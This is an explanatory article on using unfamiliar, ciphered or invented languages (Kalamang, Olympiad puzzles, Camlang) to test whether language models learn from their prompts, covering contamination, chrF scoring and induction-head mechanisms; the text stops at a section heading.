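# Learning a new language from the prompt as a test of whether language models generalise

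## How an unfamiliar language is used to test a model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, and this training sets the numerical weights that determine its predictions. After training, a model can also learn a task from the text of a prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and some tests measure it with an unfamiliar language. The prompt contains a grammar, a dictionary or a few translated sentences for a language that should be absent from the model's training data, and the model has to translate new sentences or answer questions in that language.

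Part of the appeal of such tests comes from doubts about what ordinary ones measure.

### Memorised items, near-copies and prior knowledge

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks are public, and copies soon spread to code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, and from there into the training data of later models. Because of this contamination, a high score may reflect recall rather than the reasoning the benchmark was designed to test. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which Zhang and colleagues gave models a new, unpublished counterpart of GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. In some model families, accuracy was up to 13% lower than on GSM8K.

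The most obvious way for a model to earn undeserved credit on a test is to have memorised the questions. Outsiders can seldom check for this because few developers publish their training data. The developers of Olmo 3 do, and Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched that data in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They found that one of the training datasets contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

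Near-copies of test items are harder to find than exact ones. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a "semantic duplicate" of a test item when the two share the same core logic in different wording, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They converted about 260 gigabytes of Olmo's training text into numerical vectors, retrieved the passages closest to each test item and had another model judge the matches. Every item in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one near-copy, as did 76% of the items from the harder CodeForces set. Standard filters mostly look for shared strings of characters, and the best single filter the researchers tried removed 6.5% of the pairs. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that even if the original questions are deleted from the training data, paraphrases, fragments of solutions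 and synthetic data can still lead a model to the answer.

Training on near-copies of some test questions can even raise a model's score on questions that have no copy in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on near-copies of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Accuracy did not rise on a related benchmark, but that comparison is weakened because Olmo's answers there were close to guesses before the extra training.

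A model's prior knowledge of a language can spoil the test even if the puzzle has been kept secret. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Welsh. The solver may be given Welsh sentences with their English translations and be expected to work out the rules, but GPT-5 can already translate Welsh, so it does not need to.

A model can also score well because it already knows a related language. In Interlingua, a constructed (deliberately invented) language, "free and equal in dignity" is *libere e equal in dignitate*, which a model trained on English and Italian needs little help to translate. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) had twelve models translate 21 existing constructed languages. When translating into English, the models with downloadable weights averaged 35.2 out of 100 on languages that take their vocabulary from natural ones, and 14.5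 on languages whose inventors made up the words. Relying on a related language is fine for a user who wants a translation, but it means a high score doesn't show that the model learned the new language from the prompt.

Using a language absent from the training data seems to rule out memorised test items, near-copies of them and prior knowledge of the words. Many such languages exist. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, the web has data for around 1,500 of the world's 7,000 or so languages. Training a model on English alone and then testing it on, say, Mandarin might be even cleaner, but *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rejects that plan because the training would cost too much and the result would provide little evidence about leading models, which are nearly all multilingual.

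A language may be less unfamiliar to a model than it seems, for two reasons. The model draws on what it has learned about languages in general, much as an adult learner does. The test also needs teaching material, which for a real language is usually published and may have been in the training data.

### Four designs

One design gives the model, in the prompt, a description of a real low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training. The standard case is Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers. The model receives a 500-page grammar book, a word list and a set of parallel examples (sentences with their translations), and translates short sentences in both directions. A grammar book of this type offers two kinds of help: grammatical explanations, which state rules in prose, and examples with a gloss, which labels each morpheme (the smallest meaningful part of a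 word). *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) reprints an example in which the Kalamang form *sor=at* has the gloss "fish=OBJ": *sor* is "fish", and *at* marks it as the object of the verb. A good translation score alone does not show which kind of help the model used.

Linguistics Olympiad problems supply far less. They come from competitions for secondary school students and are written to be solvable without knowing any foreign language or advanced linguistics. In the common "Rosetta Stone" type, the solver sees a few sentences or phrases with their translations, infers the rules, and then translates new ones. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) analyses 53 such puzzles from the United Kingdom competition, which contain between 6 and 38 examples each, with an average of 16. In another type, "chaos and order", the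 translations are scrambled and the solver has to match them up. Students at the international contest must also explain the rules they found, and they get points for the explanation.

Published Olympiad problems can end up in a model's training data. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by testing models on the 2026 international problems before the contest took place. Members of the jury and problem committee uploaded the problems to a private dataset, which neither the participants nor the other organisers saw. This rules out memorised problems and near-copies, but it does not rule out prior knowledge of the languages, which in 2026 included Central Alaskan Yup'ik and Komnzo, a language of Papua New Guinea.

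The remaining designs address the model's prior knowledge directly. Obfuscation changes the spelling of a real language so that it looks new but keeps its grammar. *Rashid* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) replaces every letter of a language such as French with another letter, vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants, and presents the result to the model under an invented name. The prompt can include dictionary entries for the words in the input, three translated examples, grammatical labels for each word and a short profile of the word order. The main task is translation to and from English. Because the cipher is reversible, the experimenters can convert the output back into French and evaluate it with existing tools for French.

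This design works only if models cannot recognise the disguised language, and Bafna and colleagues checked this in two ways. Models could not undo the cipher even with step-by-step instructions. In a no-context control, which poses the same question without the material needed to answer it, the output was unrelated to the input and scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU, an older measure of word overlap. However, the disguised text keeps French word order, French idioms and the way French vocabulary divides up meanings. Swapping letters can also break sound patterns such as vowel harmony, in which the vowels of a suffix depend on those of the stem. *LingOly-TOO* applies the same idea to Olympiad puzzles, with letter swaps that specialists chose by hand so that each puzzle remains solvable.

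Ciphers also let experimenters vary the teaching material. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) uses "explicit learning", a term from second-language research, to mean learning a feature from a stated rule rather than from examples. In its experiments on enciphered French and Latin, the prompt includes dictionary entries by default, and the experimenters vary whether it also includes excerpts from a grammar book or the translated sentences in those excerpts.

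An invented language has no real language underneath it. Liu and colleagues created one called Camlang. The model gets a grammar book and a bilingual dictionary, then has to answer everyday commonsense questions written in Camlang. They chose questions that models already answer well in English, so that a failure would point to the language rather than the subject matter. Each of Camlang's grammatical features occurs in some human language, but its makers know of no language that combines them all. They wanted a language that people could learn, since arbitrary rules would turn the exercise into symbol manipulation and make a failure hard to interpret. Older constructed languages such as Klingon and Esperanto cannot fill this role because they already have dictionaries and fan sites. Jeong and colleagues collected more than 21 million sentence pairs from such sources, nearly all of them in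 Esperanto.

### A worked example

The following language, Kelpan, is invented here for illustration. Its five sentences work like a very small Rosetta Stone problem.

| | Kelpan | English |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mava rem tiko | The child sees the dog. |
| 2 | tiko rem mava | The dog sees the child. |
| 3 | sulu pok tiko | The child follows the bird. |
| 4 | mava remne tiko | The children see the dog. |
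| 5 | tiko pokne sulu | The birds follow the child. |

The task is to translate "The dogs follow the bird."

A solver working from the examples starts with the vocabulary. The only word that sentences 1 and 3 share is *tiko*, and the only participant they share is the child, so *tiko* is "child". Between sentences 1 and 2, *mava* and *tiko* swap positions and *rem* stays where it is, while the dog and the child swap roles in the English, so *mava* is "dog" and *rem* is "see". Comparing sentences 3 and 5 in the same way gives *sulu* for "bird" and *pok* for "follow". The solver then works out the word order. In sentence 1 the child does the seeing and *tiko* is last, so the doer comes at the end and the one acted on comes at the beginning. Sentence 4 differs from sentence 1 only in the verb ending *-ne*, and its translation differs only in having "children" instead of "child". Kelpan therefore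 marks a plural doer on the verb and not on the noun, which sentence 5 confirms. The answer is *sulu pokne mava*.

Now suppose the prompt contains a word list and this rule: "Put the one acted on first, then the verb, then the doer. If the doer is plural, add *-ne* to the verb. Nouns never change." The solver looks up *sulu*, *pok* and *mava*, puts the bird first and the dogs last, adds *-ne*, and gets the same sentence without having to infer anything. The rule also covers sentences in which more than one creature is acted on. None of the five examples is like this, so they do not show whether *-ne* would appear there too.

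A solver who replaces each English word with its Kelpan equivalent and keeps the English order writes *mava pok sulu*. Every word is correct, but the sentence means "The bird follows the dog." Word matching would work in a language whose grammar resembled that of English, so whether a test can distinguish learning from lookup depends on the choice of language and questions.

### Scoring an answer

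The strictest score is exact match, which marks an answer correct only if it is identical to the reference answer, so *mava pok sulu* scores zero. Exact match suits the short answers of Olympiad problems, but it gives an answer with a formatting slip the same score as a completely wrong one. It is also of little use for long sentences, which have many good translations.

For translation, researchers mostly use chrF, which Popović (2015), in *CHRF*, introduced, or its extension chrF++. It compares the answer and the reference as strings of characters, ignoring spaces:

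$$\text{chrF}_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Here *P*, the precision, is the share of character sequences in the answer that also occur in the reference. *R*, the recall, is the share of sequences in the reference that also occur in the answer. Both are calculated separately for each sequence length from one to six characters, then averaged over the six lengths. Recall counts β times as much as precision. Popović (2017) settled on β = 2 in *CHRF++*, and scores usually range from 0 to 100. The wrong Kelpan sentence scores 37 on this scale, although it reverses who follows whom.

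Khouja and colleagues describe a real case of the same kind from a puzzle on Ulwa. The model had to translate "your iguana", with "your" in the plural. The puzzle supplies the word for iguana, *kahma*. The marker for plural "your", *-mana-*, goes inside the word, so the correct answer is *kahmanama*. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*, with the wrong form of the marker in the wrong place. This answer scores zero on exact match. For chrF, each sequence in one word can match at most one in the other, which gives the following counts.

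| Sequence length | In *kahmana* | In *kahmanama* | Shared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average | | | | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Precision is perfect because the wrong answer is the first seven letters of the right one. With β = 2 the score is 5 × 1.00 × 0.668 / (4 × 1.00 + 0.668) = 0.716, or about 72 out of 100. Much of that credit requires no grammar, since a model that copied *kahma* from the puzzle would score about 46, averaging over sequences of up to five letters, the full length of the word. chrF gives more credit for copying words from the puzzle when the answers depend on only small changes to them, so *LingOly-TOO* uses exact match only.

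Popović had also wondered whether some chrF scores were too high, and introduced chrF++ in response. It adds whole words and pairs of words to the average, which brought the scores slightly closer to human judgements of translation quality. For *kahmana*, this adds one failed word comparison and lowers the score from 72 to about 61, which is still high for a wrong answer.

Partial credit also inflates scores on whole tests. In the *IOL-AI Challenge*, the organisers' best baseline model scored 19.7 on chrF and 4.5 on exact match. A perfect answer earns full marks on both, so roughly 15 of the 19.7 points came from incorrect answers. Sánchez and colleagues expected chrF to be too lenient and exact match too harsh, and ranked systems by the geometric mean of the two. When the Olympiad jury graded five of the systems by hand, the order stayed the same, but the three weaker systems scored about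 13 points lower than on the automatic measure. Partial credit explains only some of that gap, because the jury also marked the explanations, which the automatic measure ignores.

For ordinary translation, chrF can still be a good measure. In Popović's first experiments, a version with β = 3 agreed with human rankings more closely than BLEU did in 80% of the comparisons. But those experiments tested translation between well-resourced languages, and a model that barely knows a language makes different kinds of errors. Bafna and colleagues found that word-for-word substitution into their disguised languages raised chrF but barely changed two measures that take account of meaning. *Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that chrF was noisier than exact match on Olympiad-style puzzles. A chrF score in an unfamiliar language is therefore hard to interpret without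 a baseline. Aycock and colleagues provide one for Kalamang, where replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent scores 18.9 on chrF++ into Kalamang and 18.2 into English.

### Two positions

NLP News, in discussing Kalamang, takes the position that models can learn to translate a new language from the materials in the prompt. On this view, a good score shows a general ability to learn and apply an unfamiliar system, and better models will do so more fully.

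Liu and colleagues argue instead that most of the models they tested mainly match words with their translations and fill the gaps with patterns from languages they were trained on. If so, a model can score well after learning little of the new grammar, but its score should fall when questions depend on that grammar.

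## The case that models learn new languages from what they read

If a model cannot translate a language at all without help, but translates it well once the prompt contains a description of it, the description must have supplied what was missing. The case that models learn languages from the prompt rests on this inference, and the first prominent test of it used Kalamang.

### One grammar book

Garrett Tanzer and colleagues released the Kalamang benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book, in 2023. Eline Visser, the linguist who wrote the grammar, was a co-author, and the Kalamang-speaking community gave permission. According to NLP News, Kalamang has two advantages besides its near-absence from the web. It has no close relative with many speakers, which limits how much languages the model was trained on can help, and its Latin script is easy for models to process.

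The materials are the grammar, a word list with parts of speech and English definitions, and 375 sentence pairs. *Cartridges* (2025), a later paper on compact representations of long documents, describes two shorter versions of the book. One has about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and combines an overview chapter, a table of morphemes and the whole word list. The other has about 100,000 tokens and contains the chapters that the benchmark's makers thought most useful for translation.

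These materials may not have been enough for anyone to translate as well as a native speaker, so Tanzer learned Kalamang from them to provide a more realistic comparison. Tanzer read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated the test sentences over several weeks, using the sentence pairs and the internet for reference. Every model in the original evaluation did worse than Tanzer, and Claude 2 came closest.

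In February 2024 Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in about 700,000 words at once, enough for all the Kalamang materials. According to Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* (2024), Google's technical report concluded that the model learned to translate English into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content". The report's premise was that if a language is nearly absent from the web, a model has to learn it from the prompt.

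Translation into Kalamang is stronger evidence than translation into English, because a model translating into English can recognise a few words and guess a sensible sentence around them, whereas a model translating into Kalamang has to produce Kalamang words in Kalamang forms. But few people can check translations into Kalamang. Slator quotes a sceptic who asked whether any of the 200 or so speakers had judged them. Researchers can calculate chrF without a speaker, but when the output differs from the reference, only someone who knows the language can tell whether it is a mistake or a good alternative. Aycock and colleagues, who later worked with the same book, had no Kalamang speaker among them and so did not attempt a qualitative assessment of translations into the language.

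The human comparison also involved only one learner, and a model that matches a learner can still be far below a fluent speaker. Both evaluations are out of date, since Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are several generations old.

### Newly written puzzles

Visser's grammar came out in 2022, so a model could have been trained on it. The same is true of published Olympiad puzzles. To avoid this problem, Chi and colleagues wrote new Olympiad-style puzzles about languages with very little text online, and released them in 2024 as modeLing. The set has 41 puzzles containing 272 problems, according to *UNVEILING* (2025), a study of what makes such puzzles hard for models.

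One puzzle uses Rapa Nui, the language of Easter Island. *Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models* reprints nine of its translated sentences, including these three:

| Rapa Nui | English |
|---|---|
| tike'a au koe | I see you. |
| ŋau tātou ivi | We bite the bone. |
| pu'a tātou manu | We hit the bird. |

The task is to translate "The bird bites you." Comparing the example sentences shows that the verb comes first, then the doer, then the one acted on. The word for "bird", *manu*, appears in the examples only as the thing hit, at the end of a sentence. The solver has to move it to the middle to get the correct answer, *ŋau manu koe*. Translating word for word in English order gives *manu ŋau koe*, which is wrong under exact-match scoring.

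*Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models* ran the whole set with and without the translated examples. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, averaged over three runs.

| Model | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.5 | 61.8 |

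Scores in the first column, the no-context control, are all close to zero. The few correct answers without examples each came from a different language, which would be surprising if a model had memorised a puzzle. The scores in the second column therefore depend almost entirely on the examples. The larger Llama models also score higher than the smaller ones, as expected if the puzzles measure a general ability.

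The control cannot rule out help from related languages, because a model might need the examples to recognise which related languages to use. Bangime, spoken in Mali, offers a partial check because it has no known relatives. GPT-4o still solved 27.8% of the Bangime problems in the ordinary setting. That is well below its average, so related languages may help a lot, though the Bangime problems may also be harder.

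modeLing is one of the easier collections. *UNVEILING* reports that earlier models scored 40 to 60% on it, compared with about 25% on problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad. Newer models do better on puzzles of the same translated-example type. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored human entrants on puzzles from the United Kingdom competition. Those puzzles are public, so this result is better evidence about current ability than about leakage. On versions that the researchers rewrote with scrambled translations, both models tended to get either everything right or nothing, especially when the puzzle depended on morphology.

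### How a transformer picks up a pattern from the prompt

A few translated sentences can improve a model's output without teaching it anything. If a prompt contains three English sentences with Spanish translations, a model will translate a fourth, but three sentences are far too few to learn Spanish from. The examples only show the model which of its existing skills to use. To study whether a model can learn a language from the prompt, researchers need languages it doesn't already know.

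*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) generated such languages at random. Each language is the set of strings that a small abstract machine with between 4 and 12 states can produce. The machine builds a string one symbol at a time. In each state it writes one of a few permitted symbols, and that symbol determines the next state. The symbols mean nothing, so the "grammar" consists only of which symbols may come next in each state.

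The researchers trained small models on many of these languages and tested them on others, so training could teach a model how to infer such languages, but not the test language itself. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from a single language, and the model had to predict every next symbol. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models, outperformed nine other designs. Most of the nine did worse than simple counting methods unless they had a lot of training data.

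The researchers then looked inside an eight-layer transformer, whose attention heads bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Heads in the second and third layers attended to the preceding symbol, and together they let each position carry information about the two symbols before it. A head in the fifth layer then attended to whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the same two symbols in the prompt.

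Suppose the pair *nh* has already appeared four times, followed three times by *x* and once by *k*. When *nh* appears again, this head attends to those four following symbols, and the model can estimate that *x* has a probability of about three quarters. In general, the estimate for a symbol *c* after the pair *ab* is

$$\hat{p}(c \mid ab) = \frac{\text{number of times } abc \text{ has occurred}}{\text{number of times } ab \text{ has been followed by any symbol}}$$

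An n-gram model predicts from counts like these, where *n* is the length of the sequences it counts. Olsson and colleagues had already found simpler "induction heads" in 2022, which match one earlier symbol instead of two.

The transformer's predictions were much like those made from such counts. Akyürek and colleagues compared predictions by total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. A twelve-layer transformer's predictions were 0.21 from those of a model that counts three-symbol sequences, 0.16 from those of a model that had learned how to weigh counts of sequences of several lengths, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. The heads also showed no sign of picking out earlier moments when the machine had been in the same state, as they might if the transformer had reconstructed the machine. Still, the researchers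 could recover some information about the states from the network's internal activity, and more from transformers than from the other designs.

This gives the learning position a concrete mechanism by which a transformer with fixed weights can pick up regularities of a language it was not trained on and use them to continue new strings. The mechanism seems to matter for ordinary text too. When the researchers built such heads into language models with 340 million parameters, perplexity, a measure of the models' uncertainty about the next word, fell by up to 6.7%. Work on the mechanism continues, for example in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026).

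However, the experiment involved no meanings or translation, and the transformers were small and trained only for this task. A sceptic could accept all the findings and still argue that counting short sequences is only a refined form of pattern matching.

### Rules without example sentences

A model can learn a language by counting word patterns only if the prompt contains sentences in that language. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes fictional languages in ordinary English, gives almost no examples of them, and uses rules under which familiar word patterns favour the wrong answer. The paper argues against a strong reading of "stochastic parrot", a phrase Bender and colleagues coined in 2021. On this reading, a model's behaviour depends only on which symbols tend to occur near which others.

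They tested GPT-4o (their table of model details lists the older GPT-4), OLMo 2 32B, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Llama was a base model, not trained to follow instructions. They tested Qwen both with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave each model each task 50 times in separate conversations, in up to three wordings.

In the first family of tasks, models wrote stories. One prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as VF, PX and ZD, as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. A second prompt contained the same list but asked for a story in English, and a third asked for an English story with no list. In GPT-4o's stories, the listed pairs typically made up 57% of all letter pairs when the prompt asked for the new language, and 0.2% when it asked for English. The first two prompts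 should have given similar results if the model merely repeated whatever the prompt contained. OLMo and thinking Qwen showed the same contrast, but Llama did not reliably do so.

This shows that models respond to a prompt's instructions about how to use a list, which falls short of learning a language. The invented stories had no meaning that could be checked, and a model could produce one by stringing together letters from the list.

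The second family kept English but added an extra, irrelevant verb to every clause, marked with the ending *-qw*. One version of the prompt described the extra verb only as irrelevant, while the other required the two verbs to be unrelated and the extra one to feel random. Zimmerman and colleagues measured how close the two verbs were in meaning, on a scale where values near 1 indicate very similar words and values near 0 indicate unrelated ones. The median across all models fell from 0.90 in the first version to 0.20 in the second, and even Llama fell from 0.87 to 0.34.

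Verbs that occur together in English are usually related, so the models had to go against a strong pattern, and they did so imperfectly. GPT-4o produced 1,085 correctly marked verbs in the first version but only 594 in the second. It also sometimes put the ending on the wrong verb, as in "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly".

The third family, translation, has an answer key, so it is most like the other tests in this field. In one task the model had to translate two sentences from one fictional language into another. The sentences mean "Mary spoke to her mother. Her mother smiled." The first language marks the past tense with *-qw*, but the second uses *-qw* for the future and *-jx* for the past, so a model that copies the endings gets the tense wrong. The second language also builds words for relatives from a pronoun, the word *mqi* ("before") and a name, so "Mary's mother" is *pxmqiMary*,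 literally "she-before-Mary".

The prompt did include one finished word of this type, *vfmqimqiJohn*, "he-before-before-John", for John's grandfather. GPT-4o often followed it too closely and wrote *vfmqimqiMary*, so its sentence had Mary speaking to her grandfather. Qwen in thinking mode did much better. Many of its answers had the right word order, tense and family term, and their only error was a missing letter in a verb.

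All five set-ups came closer to the answer key than random strings did, but that is easy to do. The source sentences share names and verb stems with the answer, so even a model that copied them unchanged would beat random strings.

The last task removes this overlap. The model had to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." into a language of digits and punctuation marks. The prompt gave about 17 rules in words. For example, "eight" is "cat", "nine" is "to be", and "zero" is the space between words. The first sentence works out as follows.

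| 354 | 0 | 756 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 95! | - |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | (space) | mother's | (space) | cat | (space) | was happy | (full stop) |

In *354*, the 3 is a pronoun, the 5 makes it female and the 4 makes it possessive. In *95!*, the 9 is "to be", the 5 marks the past tense and the exclamation mark adds happiness. The function of the 5 therefore depends on the word it attaches to.

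Most models failed. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, thinking Qwen had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. But Qwen sometimes produced the whole answer, *354075608095!-3408607095#-*, without an error, and a 26-character string is too long to get right by luck. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for the answer and did not find it. A model built only from sequence counts in those collections could not predict how the answer continued.

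These exact answers are the best evidence in the study. Zimmerman and colleagues call their result an existence proof. They argue that if superficial statistics cannot explain some of the output, the strong parrot hypothesis is false, however often models fail. They conclude that models can form abstractions from the meaning of an instruction. They do not claim that models understand as people do, that the results demonstrate reasoning, or that the experiment reveals how the network represents these abstractions. They also stress that familiar forms still strongly influence what models write, and they use this to explain the steep drop on the digit language.

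The evidence that at least one model can learn a new language from its prompt holds up well, but it is narrow. The exact translations came from one model on short texts. That model did far worse on the digit language with its thinking mode off, so being able to write out intermediate steps apparently mattered a great deal. The failures are less informative, because all the models tested were well behind the best available in 2026.

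### Is following an instruction learning a language?

One objection is that Qwen merely carried out a list of 17 instructions, as a person might decode a message with a key, and did not learn a language. It acquired only a dozen vocabulary items, could not have held a conversation, and retained nothing after the exchange.

Zimmerman and colleagues reply that instruction following and abstraction are compatible explanations. A model needs some representation of what a new kind of instruction means in order to carry it out, and a general habit of obeying instructions does not provide one. In the digit language, for example, a model with only this habit would still have to work out that the 5 in *354* and the 5 in *95!* have different functions.

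People also learn languages partly in this way. A student who reads that German puts the verb last in subordinate clauses, and then writes one correctly, has learned something about German, even if they have to think about the rule every time. Tanzer worked on Kalamang in this way too, with the books open throughout, so disqualifying the model for looking things up would also disqualify the human baseline.

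The objection also doesn't apply to modeLing, which provides examples but doesn't state the rules. A model that produces *ŋau manu koe* has inferred the word order from those examples and applied it to a new sentence.

The objection is still partly right. In these experiments, "learning" means using material in the prompt to handle new sentences correctly, not gaining lasting fluency. Most of the experiments also involve only a few rules, which models infer in ModeLing and apply in the fictional languages. A real grammar has hundreds of interacting rules, and only the Kalamang test comes near that size. But the overall score on that test doesn't show whether the model used the book's explanations or only its translated examples.

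### What the position predicts

If models learn new languages from what they read, removing the teaching material should reduce their scores to almost nothing, as happened with modeLing. Stating a rule correctly should also improve translation of the sentences that depend on it, even when no example shows the rule at work. A model that improved with translated examples but not with clear explanations would be evidence against this view.

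Changing the spelling of a language should do little harm if the prompt still contains everything needed to solve the problem. Unusual grammar may be harder, as it is for people, but a capable model should manage when the prompt describes the grammar fully. Stronger models should also do better on languages invented after their training ended, where memory cannot explain the improvement.

Errors provide another test. A model that has partly learned a grammar should make mistakes that are scattered or that reflect a misread rule, such as putting *-qw* on the wrong verb. If it instead keeps using English word order or the forms of a related language, it is probably matching words and filling the gaps with patterns from its training.

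## The case that models match words and fall back on what they know

Camlang, the language that Liu and colleagues invented, is the most thorough test of whether models use a grammar or only look up words and guess how they fit together.

### Building Camlang

A Cambridge linguistics student who had invented languages before led the design, and three other students from Cambridge and Oxford helped refine it. They combined features from unrelated language families. Vowel harmony comes from Turkic languages. Consonant mutation, in which a consonant changes because of what is next to it, comes from Celtic ones. A topic or an emphasised phrase can move to the front of the sentence, as in Romance languages. The verb normally comes last.

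Four linguistics students independently translated the same English texts into Camlang to find gaps in its grammar. Each translated 207 sentences over three rounds, from simple stories to long interviews. When their translations differed because a rule was missing or unclear, the team revised the grammar. A score for how many two-word sequences their translations shared rose from 19 out of 100 in the first round to 41 in the third, even though the texts got harder. Some of the remaining differences are legitimate, because Camlang allows more than one way to say most things.

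The finished grammar book is only 453 sentences long. The dictionary has 1,511 entries, of which 698 are invented roots and 588 derive from other Camlang words. The rest are 80 loans from obscure sources, 42 recognisable international words such as *rajdiw*, "radio", and compounds. Some derivations are easy to guess, such as *cakma*, "work", from *cak*, "to work", but others are not, such as *kökkys*, "hope", from *kök*, "to look". The dictionary given to the models left out the etymologies, which might have helped them draw on outside knowledge.

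Liu and colleagues also compared Camlang with real languages, using the features recorded in the World Atlas of Language Structures. Camlang matches English on 44% of the comparable features, Mandarin on 45% and Turkish on 63%. A model trained on Turkish may therefore have already learned some similar grammar, but none of the major languages checked matches Camlang closely.

### Why looking up words is not enough

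The word *lichéwcymyśür* means "when you are answering". None of its seven parts appears in the form that the grammar book and dictionary list. Capital letters in the listed forms stand for sounds that vary with their surroundings.

| In the word | Listed form | Function |
|---|---|---|
| li | lI | "you" |
| chew | x + cew | a linking marker, then the verb "answer" |
| cy | partial copy of the verb | the action is in progress |
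| my | mA | turns the verb into a noun |
| śür | s + jUr | "of", then "at" |

The word literally means something like "at your answering". Joining the listed forms would give *lixcéwcemasjur*, which is not a possible word of Camlang. A reader has to undo the sound changes before using the dictionary, because it lists the verb as *cew* and the word contains *chew*. A reader who finds *cew* knows that the word has to do with answering, but still needs the grammar to work out the person, the timing and the link to the rest of the sentence.

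### Forty-seven questions

The test questions come from CommonsenseQA, an English set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Liu and colleagues drew 50 at random and repaired or removed the ambiguous ones, which left 47. They also replaced some words that were missing from the dictionary, for example changing "weasel" to "cat" in a question about how the animal could reach another continent. Each question has six options, the last of them "none of the above", so guessing would score about 17%.

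Some models had the whole grammar book and dictionary in the prompt, while others had tools for searching them. The one human participant, a first-year linguistics student at Oxford, used the same two resources and answered the English versions afterwards. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Camlang, materials in prompt | Camlang, search tools | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 21.3 | 89.4 |
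| o4-mini | – | 25.5 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.4 | – | 85.1 |
| o3 | 46.8 | 27.7 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 95.7 |
| Human participant | 87.2 | – | 91.5 |

(The paper's abstract gives GPT-5 98% in English, but in the detailed results that score belongs to o3.)

The high English scores confirm that the models failed because of the language. The student lost only about four points between English and Camlang.

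Liu and colleagues tested some models both with search tools and with everything in the prompt, and the tools did not help any of them. The researchers suggest that this is because the dictionary lists stems while the questions contain inflected words, so a model has to work out the stem before searching, whereas with everything in the prompt it can spot a similar-looking entry. That explains only part of the failure, because on one question GPT-4o reported that it could not find *müś*, "live", which the dictionary lists in exactly that form.

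### Right answers and wrong readings

A correct choice among six options may be luck, so Liu and colleagues had annotators read the explanations behind all 169 correct answers. The annotators judged whether each explanation showed a proper parse of the question, an understanding of its meaning and an understanding of the options, and whether each of these was complete.

The strict standard requires all three to be correct and complete. The moderate standard requires a full and correct parse but allows gaps in the meanings. The lenient standard allows gaps in the parse too, as long as the meanings are not wrong. The table shows how many of the 47 questions were answered to each standard when the prompt included the materials.

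| | Correct answers | Strict | Moderate | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| o3 | 22 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| Human participant | 41 | 26 | 28 | 32 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the models' successes come from matching words. The evidence is good for DeepSeek-R1, which parsed the question wrongly in 14 of its 19 correct answers and misunderstood it in 13. GPT-4o parsed the question wrongly and misunderstood both the question and the options every time.

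GPT-5's score of zero is misleading, though. Its parse was correct in 15 of its 22 correct answers, and complete in 10 of those. It understood the options in 20 of the 22, but it never wrote out what all of them meant, so it could not have met the strict standard however well it parsed. The researchers asked the student for explanations, but the prompt only "allowed" the models to write out their reasoning. Liu and colleagues accept that the models may have taken steps they didn't write down. The student still did better, with a correct parse in 38 of 41 correct answers, but that gap is much narrower than the gap between 0 and 26 under the strict standard.

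The annotators did not examine wrong answers, so there is no count of how many of GPT-5's 25 errors came from misreading the grammar and how many from failing to find the words.

### How much 47 questions and one student can show

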